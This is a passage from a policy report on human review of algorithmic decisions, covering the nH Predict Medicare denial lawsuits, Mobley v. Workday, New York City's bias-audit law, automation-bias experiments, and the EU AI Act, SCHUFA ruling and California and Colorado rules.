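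In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed two contract-based claims to proceed. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over evidence about how much authority its staff really had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers documents on whether UnitedHealth designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and on the work of the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or underlying data, so the patients' lawyers can examine how managers used the predictions but not the model itself.

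The magistrate judge did not resolve whether nH Predict determines coverage. The patients' lawyers had until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

Both cases could still fail because federal law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage. In July 2026, a federal appeals court used that reasoning to reject a separate suit over how UnitedHealthcare marketed its plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). That court's rulings do not bind judges in Kentucky or Minnesota, but Humana has preserved the same argument for appeal.

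### Denial rates with and without nH Predict

The Senate subcommittee's staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. They found that UnitedHealthcare had denied 8.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed. The table shows the share of admission requests that Humana and UnitedHealthcare denied:

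| Facility | Humana, 2019 | Humana, 2022 | UnitedHealthcare, 2019 | UnitedHealthcare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 7.1% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 55.4% | 51.3% | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 57.3% | 61.4% | 53.7% | 83.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year after naviHealth started working for the insurer. The increase is weak evidence against nH Predict because the lawsuits mostly concern stays that ended early. UnitedHealthcare also told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions.

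Denials also rose steeply in rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. A naviHealth employee stated under oath that the company does not use nH Predict for those facilities, and the Minnesota court accepted this. Something else must have raised denials there, and it may also have raised them in nursing facilities. One possible cause is a separate automated model that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021. Reviewers denied more requests when they used it, and the company attributed the increase to evidence overlooked in earlier reviews.

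Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities fell slightly over the same period, although it had a contract with naviHealth throughout. The subcommittee could not establish how far Humana used predictions to deny care. The subcommittee's staff suggested that Humana gave contractors more freedom to leave people out of decisions. They based this partly on a company policy that used the term "augmented intelligence" for Humana's own tools and "artificial intelligence" for contractors' tools. The wording is weak evidence, since the policy also covered contractors' systems where applicable.

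Managers can also influence reviewers without an algorithm. In late 2021 Humana trained its reviewers on long-term acute care hospitals, stressing their high cost and suggesting ways to explain a denial. Its denial rate for those hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, which probably lowered the 2020 rate.

### Rules that require a clinician's decision

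Medicare requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review a request before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. Since January 2024, an insurer may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they may use AI to "assist" in predicting a patient's length of stay but must judge medical necessity based on "the individual patient's circumstances".

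Some states have similar laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care on medical grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally. These laws probably do little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal Medicare standards override state law except on licensing and insurers' solvency.

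The Senate subcommittee objected that Medicare had not told insurers how to stop a prediction from influencing the clinician who makes the decision. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that their internal committees write rules to protect reviewers' independence. Some commenters had asked Medicare, when it updated its reporting rules in 2024, to make insurers report which AI tools and people were involved in each decision. The agency declined because it did not think the information was worth the extra work for insurers.

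### Records that would show whether review is real

To check whether medical directors read the records, an insurer could start with the time they spend on each case. Two minutes is too short to read a long medical record, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, since they may have left the file open while doing something else. UnitedHealthcare found that a tool for locating evidence in medical records saved six to ten minutes per request. Reviewers may have saved that time by finding the right page sooner or by reading less. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would help distinguish between the two.

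The override rate is the share of cases in which staff depart from the estimate. If coordinators extend only 2% of stays beyond the predicted date, the predictions may be excellent or the coordinators may be afraid to disagree. To find out which, the insurer could give 100 of the same files to clinicians who have not seen the estimates. If these clinicians would have extended 30 of the stays, the low override rate is a sign of pressure or automation bias. The insurer should also check how many denials fall on or just after the predicted date. Patients recover at different speeds, so a sharp peak there would suggest that staff are timing denials to match the estimate.

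Reversals on appeal are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong, because few denials are appealed. The people suing Humana say that more than 90% of its denials are reversed on appeal, but in 2022 Medicare Advantage members appealed fewer than 10% of all denied requests. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 and 90 of those appeals succeed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, because nobody has checked the other 900.

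A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong, either. The patient's doctor may have sent better records with the appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer may also reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an outside reviewer, because losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. Repeated denials also distort the figure. If Merkley's account is right, one patient had at least seven successful appeals in a month.

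An insurer could improve its reversal rate without treating most patients better. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee worried that the company would focus on these cases instead of on wrongful denials generally. Fewer appeals would then succeed, but patients who were unlikely to appeal would be no better off.

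To avoid these problems, an insurer can review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. Suppose independent clinicians examine 400 of them, using the medical notes from the day of each decision and without seeing the algorithm's estimate. If they judge 60 to be wrong, the error rate among denials is about 15%, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Humana could do this for the cases naviHealth handled only if its contract gave it access to the individual files and predictions.

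## Employers and Workday: who decides when software screens applicants

Someone who applies for a job online usually gets a short email or no reply and cannot tell whether a recruiter read the application, whereas a Medicare member who loses coverage receives a denial and can appeal it. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The case, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether a vendor can be held liable for discrimination when employers use its software to screen applicants. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone or whether Workday is liable.

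### What Mobley alleges

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the complaint of Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could infer his race and age. One job he applied for, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract role he already held there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Many employers also required an assessment or personality test, on which he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse.

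His federal claims rest on disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A plaintiff has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended the disparity.

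Lin accepted the long run of rejections as enough to let the case continue, but it would be weak proof at trial. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: more than 356 million applications submitted through Workday and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with a 3% chance at each job would have about a 5% chance of 100 straight rejections, so many people must have had such a run through bad luck alone. To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know what happened to everyone else who applied.

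### When a vendor is the employer's agent

American laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday did not recruit candidates for anyone. But the laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing who advances.

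Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, since they recommend some applicants and reject others. Lin saw no basis in the law for treating software differently from a human contractor who does the same screening.

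She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It appeared that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as the employers' agent.

Employers remain responsible when they delegate screening to a vendor. Any vendor liability is in addition to the employer's, and in California it does not depend on the employer being liable. In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that it does, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the decision (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Fellows expects employers to remain likely targets of lawsuits because they still make most hiring decisions (*The Workday AI litigation moves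 forward*, 2026). She advises them to check what their contracts say about bias testing, audits and who pays if an applicant sues.

Rejected applicants may now be more likely than federal officials to bring such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley (EEOC, 2024). But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the guidance it had cited. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

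### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people in a similar position can join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

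The standard at this stage is low, and certification only allows the plaintiffs to notify others. Workday objected that the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

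Who could join the lawsuit depended on which employers had switched on Workday's AI features. According to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025), Judge Lin ordered Workday on 29 July to list the customers using HiredScore, an AI product Workday had acquired in 2024. In August, the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) required Workday to give an outside administrator a list of all employers using its AI features. The administrator would compare that list with the employers each applicant named. The order did not decide whether the plaintiffs' lawyers would see the list.

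The rulings of 2026 mostly settled which claims could continue. In March, HR Dive reports, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees. She dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. On 22 June she let the rewritten claims proceed, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

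The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that "there is no evidence" its AI ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, and whether the software discriminates will remain undecided.

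### Two accounts of who decides

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" being challenged. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters and managers then decide whom to reject. Workday also says that its AI cannot reject anyone unless the employer participates in some way.

The plaintiffs say the software rejects applicants before a person reviews their applications. They point to rejections that arrived in the middle of the night, some within minutes of the application, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*. They also quote Workday's website, where the company promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, so it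 learns to prefer similar applicants. Workday disputes this.

Both accounts could be accurate for different employers, and even for a single vacancy. Suppose 800 people apply for a job and a feature called Candidate Skills Match labels each one "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter with a day for the task reads the 60 applications marked "strong" and rejects the other 740 with one click. The recruiter formally made every decision, but assessed only 60 applications and relied on the label to reject the rest. Lin's reading of the law covers this case, because the plaintiffs' theory is that the AI participates in the decision, which includes more than automatic rejection.

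### What settings, logs and rejection times could show

An employer could find out which account fits its own hiring from four kinds of record:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Dated history of settings | Whether AI scoring was on when the person applied, and who switched it on |
| Label or score, with its time | Whether the AI assessed this application, and how |
| Log of who opened the file | Whether a person looked before the rejection |
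| Source of the rejection | Whether a named user, a rule or a bulk action triggered it |

The timing of a rejection suggests how the decision was made but does not prove it. A reply at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after the application, was probably automatic, but it may not have involved AI. The employer may have set a simple rule that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, the employer alone would be responsible for that rule. A rejection sent during office hours two weeks later does not prove that anyone read the application, since a recruiter may have cleared several hundred unread files that morning.

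The log of opened files is more useful when the employer combines it with the labels. If recruiters opened 90% of the "strong" applications and 5% of the "low" ones, the label largely determined which ones they opened. If they opened both at similar rates, Workday's account is more convincing for that employer. As with the insurers' medical directors, opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it carefully.

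Workday's latest filing compares 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. But most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing, so the comparison would be informative only if it showed how often older and younger people advanced in each group of employers.

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler also let Workday keep its own bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used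 the results to give legal advice. But she ordered Workday to hand over records about its own workforce because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

Maatman and colleagues recommend that other companies run their bias tests through lawyers too. That protects the vendor in court, but customers can end up knowing that tests exist without seeing the results. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) suggests that, before signing a contract, employers negotiate rights to their scoring data and any bias tests. It also suggests that they keep the scores as well as the application forms.

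### Testing for unequal outcomes without the code

An employer can compare selection rates, the share of each group that advances, without seeing the vendor's code. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer can do the same calculation for age, though the rule was not written for it.

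Suppose 1,000 people apply for similar jobs at one company, and recruiters consider only those the software labels "strong" or "good".

| | Men | Women | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 | |
| Labelled "strong" or "good" | 300 (50%) | 140 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Invited to interview, of those labelled "strong" or "good" | 150 (50%) | 70 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Invited to interview, of all applicants | 150 (25%) | 70 (17.5%) | 0.70 |

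The recruiters invite half of the men and half of the women they consider, so a check of their decisions alone would find no disparity. The disparity arises earlier, when the software labels applicants. If it had given women good labels as often as men, 200 women would have reached the recruiters and about 100 would have got interviews, 30 more than did. The gap in labels is 15 percentage points, nearly five times the standard error of about 3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

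The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is unreliable in small groups. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.60, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.80 and the company would pass. In large groups, a real disparity can pass. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women give a ratio of 0.84, although 8,000 fewer women advance. The rule is also lenient when most people succeed. If 95% of men and 80% of women pass a screening test, the ratio is also 0.84, yet the test rejects women four times as often as men.

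Combining data from different jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them. For example, a company might hire 10% of applicants for engineering posts and 40% for sales posts, with no difference between the sexes in either. If 800 men and 200 women apply for engineering, and 200 men and 800 women apply for sales, the combined rates are 16% for men and 34% for women. Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job. An employer should at least compare similar jobs, but if it divides the data too finely, every group will be too small to test.

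A low ratio does not show why the groups differ. The software may have picked up a legitimate requirement that fewer women in this pool meet, and an employer can defend a disparity by showing that the requirement is necessary for the job. To look for a cause, the employer can submit pairs of test applications that are identical except for the name. For example, it might submit 200 pairs, each with one typically White name and one typically Black name, and find that the label differs in 60 pairs and that the application with the Black name gets the lower label in 46 of those. If the name made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

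Both tests need information about applicants that an employer may not have. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Lin had suggested estimating age from graduation years, which works less well for people who studied late or left the year out.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using some automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool before using it. The auditor compares either selection rates or the share of each group that scores above the median, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

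The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not require the auditor to test for age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley originally sued. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same product. Combining data helps when each employer has few applicants, but it can hide a low ratio at one of them.

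Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters make up their own minds, much as Workday says its customers do, can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no published audit might have had no audit done, might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the rules.

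Enforcement has been weak too. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. But the city department responsible relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. As at Rite Aid, people who do not know about the software have little reason to complain about it. When the department reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

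### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Employers that leave the final choice to recruiters assume that a person will notice when the software is unfair. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from high to low status. The candidates were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men, whose race participants could infer from their names and membership of student or professional groups. The researchers matched the qualifications of the candidates being compared. They also wrote the AI recommendations themselves to control how strongly these favoured one race.

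Without AI, or with AI recommendations that favoured neither group, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, whether White or non-White, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who considered the advice poor or unimportant sometimes followed it.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates helped a little. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. An employer could cheaply add such a test to recruiters' training, but the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

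These participants were not professional recruiters and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Because the candidates were equally qualified, it was also reasonable to follow the recommendation. A recruiter who does the same for one vacancy makes no visible mistake, so telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to remove the bias.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a similar result in *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

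Participants made less gender-biased choices when they had the fair AI, though their own prejudices still affected the results. Correcting the recommendations therefore helped more than relying on professionals to catch the bad ones. An employer that rents its software usually cannot correct the recommendations itself, but it can switch the feature off, hide the labels until recruiters have formed their own view, or press the vendor for a fix.

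In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Guidance alone would not help in the example of the 1,000 applicants, because a recruiter who received only the 440 well-labelled files could not know that women were missing. Someone with access to all 1,000 would have to calculate the rates and have the authority to turn off the labels.

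## What the law asks of the firm that uses the system

In the European Union, an employer that screens applicants with AI will soon be legally required to give someone that kind of authority. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides them between the provider and the deployer. California and Colorado have narrower rules, each with its own definition of what a human reviewer must do.

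The AI Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and identifying people at a distance by their faces. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

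### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the system, such as a button that halts it safely, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

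Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The table summarises how the Act divides the work. It is based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| | Provider | Deployer |
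|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Writes instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Follows the instructions and assigns competent, trained people |
| Power to intervene | Makes it possible to override and stop the system | Gives those people authority and support |
| Input data | Specifies what data the system needs, where appropriate | Checks that any data it controls is relevant and representative |
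| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Corrects the system | Monitors it, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use if necessary |

Rite Aid's first vendor refused to vouch for the accuracy of its facial recognition. Under the Act, the vendor would have had to declare the accuracy it measured. For that kind of system, the Act also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Foodstuffs North Island's published rules require two people but not separate checks.

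To comply, the deployer must give reviewers authority they can use in practice. STAT reported that naviHealth's staff risked dismissal for departing from an algorithm's estimate. A reviewer in that position arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The article does not mention time, but a reviewer with two minutes per case can do little with training or authority. The "support" it requires could include enough time. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may settle whether it does.

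A deployer must suspend its use of a system, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, even when used as instructed. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that discriminates could qualify even if it physically hurts nobody. But the deployer monitors the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so it is less likely to find discrimination if the vendor's instructions leave out bias checks.

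Six months is a short time to keep logs, because borrowers in the earlier bank example took 12 months to show whether they would default, and the Workday lawsuit covers applications going back to 2020. Financial institutions have different rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, and they satisfy the Act's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in that law.

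Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes or helps make a decision about them. Rejected job applicants would then at least know that software was involved, which most of the people in the Workday case could only guess.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm could change a system's purpose this way by accident. If its recruiters start using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the firm may become the provider of a hiring system without writing any code. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment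 of compliance, even though it has never seen the model's training data.

Ordinary adjustments should not turn a deployer into a provider. A modification is substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A deployer that picks a threshold from the range in the instructions should remain a deployer. The same should probably be true of one that trains a model on local records in a way the vendor designed and assessed, as Epic's customers do with version 2 of its sepsis model. A lender that retrained a vendor's credit score on its own initiative would run a much bigger risk of becoming a provider.

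The Omnibus spelled out what the original provider must give a firm that takes over its role: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors of general-purpose models have an obvious reason to put that prohibition in their terms, and a firm that ignored it would have a provider's duties without a right to the vendor's help.

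An ordinary deployer has no comparable right under the Act to access the system for testing. It receives the instructions for use and has to negotiate for anything more, much as an American bank does with its vendors.

### Who assesses the effects on fundamental rights

Some deployers also have to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most Annex III uses. It also applies to any firm that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess and price risk in life and health insurance. A bank that buys a credit score therefore has to do the assessment, but a private company that buys hiring software usually does not.

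The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or one done by the provider. The Omnibus lets it refer to any data protection assessment it has already done, and the Commission's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire.

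These changes save paperwork, but a provider's assessment may not reveal a local problem, such as the vendor's data barely covering the earlier bank's many self-employed borrowers. The article also requires only a description of the oversight. A bank could truthfully write that trained loan officers review every refusal without ever finding out whether the officers catch any mistakes.

### What already applies

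The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have started. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The main dates for deployers are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons; AI literacy duty |
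| 27 July 2026 | Weaker version of the literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, including telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

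The literacy duty covers every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. It originally required them to do their best to ensure that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter version burdened smaller firms. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, deployers should document their training and awareness programmes but do not have to certify anyone's competence. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027. Until then, a firm could run a short course, record who attended and still have a recruiter overseeing hiring software without being prepared to do so.

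Some systems may escape the high-risk duties for much longer. If a provider sold the first copy of a system before the relevant date, the duties apply to that copy and later copies of the same model only once someone significantly changes the design. A lender could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe none of the duties in Article 26 if the vendor first sold it in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. When the buyers are private, the exemption gives vendors a reason to keep an old design, even if a better one would make fewer mistakes.

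### SCHUFA: when a purchased score is itself the decision

Lenders in the EU already have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

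The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit information company, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

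Workday makes the same argument about hiring, but it failed for SCHUFA. The court reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

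The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not have that information, so the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company. Under the court's reading, the credit agency has to explain that logic and needs one of the exceptions to produce the score at all. Michalsons reports that the case then went back to the German court to decide whether a national law supplied such an exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German law regulates how firms use scores but not how agencies create them.

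Under the ruling, whether a credit agency's score counts as a decision depends on how heavily each lender relies on it, which the agency may be unable to see. An agency could ask lenders to promise to weigh other evidence, but the promise would mean little if their loan officers refused nearly everyone with a low score. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

### California and Colorado define a real review

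California's privacy regulator has written a definition of human involvement into its regulations on automated decision-making technology. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and firms already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Before using it for such decisions, which include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, firms must notify the people affected. They must also explain how the technology was used if asked, and generally let people opt out. A firm need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

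The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the firm uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects 740 unread applications with one click would fail the second condition. If someone meets all three conditions, these rules do not require the firm to give the applicant notice or an opt-out.

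Colorado's 2024 AI Act was much more ambitious than the law that replaced it. It would have required firms to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state delayed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

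The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about areas such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law still applies if a person makes the final choice. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

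Firms will have to tell people that they use the system. After an unfavourable decision, a firm has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. People can then correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs to know the main factors behind that output, although the vendor need not disclose its source code.

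Colorado's definition is stricter than California's because it specifies evidence and forbids automatic agreement. But a firm only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only to people who request it after a bad result. A lender might argue that reviewing a $500 loan costs more than the loan is worth.

Colorado's law also addresses some of the problems deployers have with their suppliers. Developers must describe a system's known limitations and tell deployers about significant updates within a reasonable time. Both must keep records for at least three years, compared with the EU's minimum of six months for logs. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination law, a court divides liability between the two companies according to their fault. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination, unless the deployer used the system in a way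 that a compliant developer had not intended.

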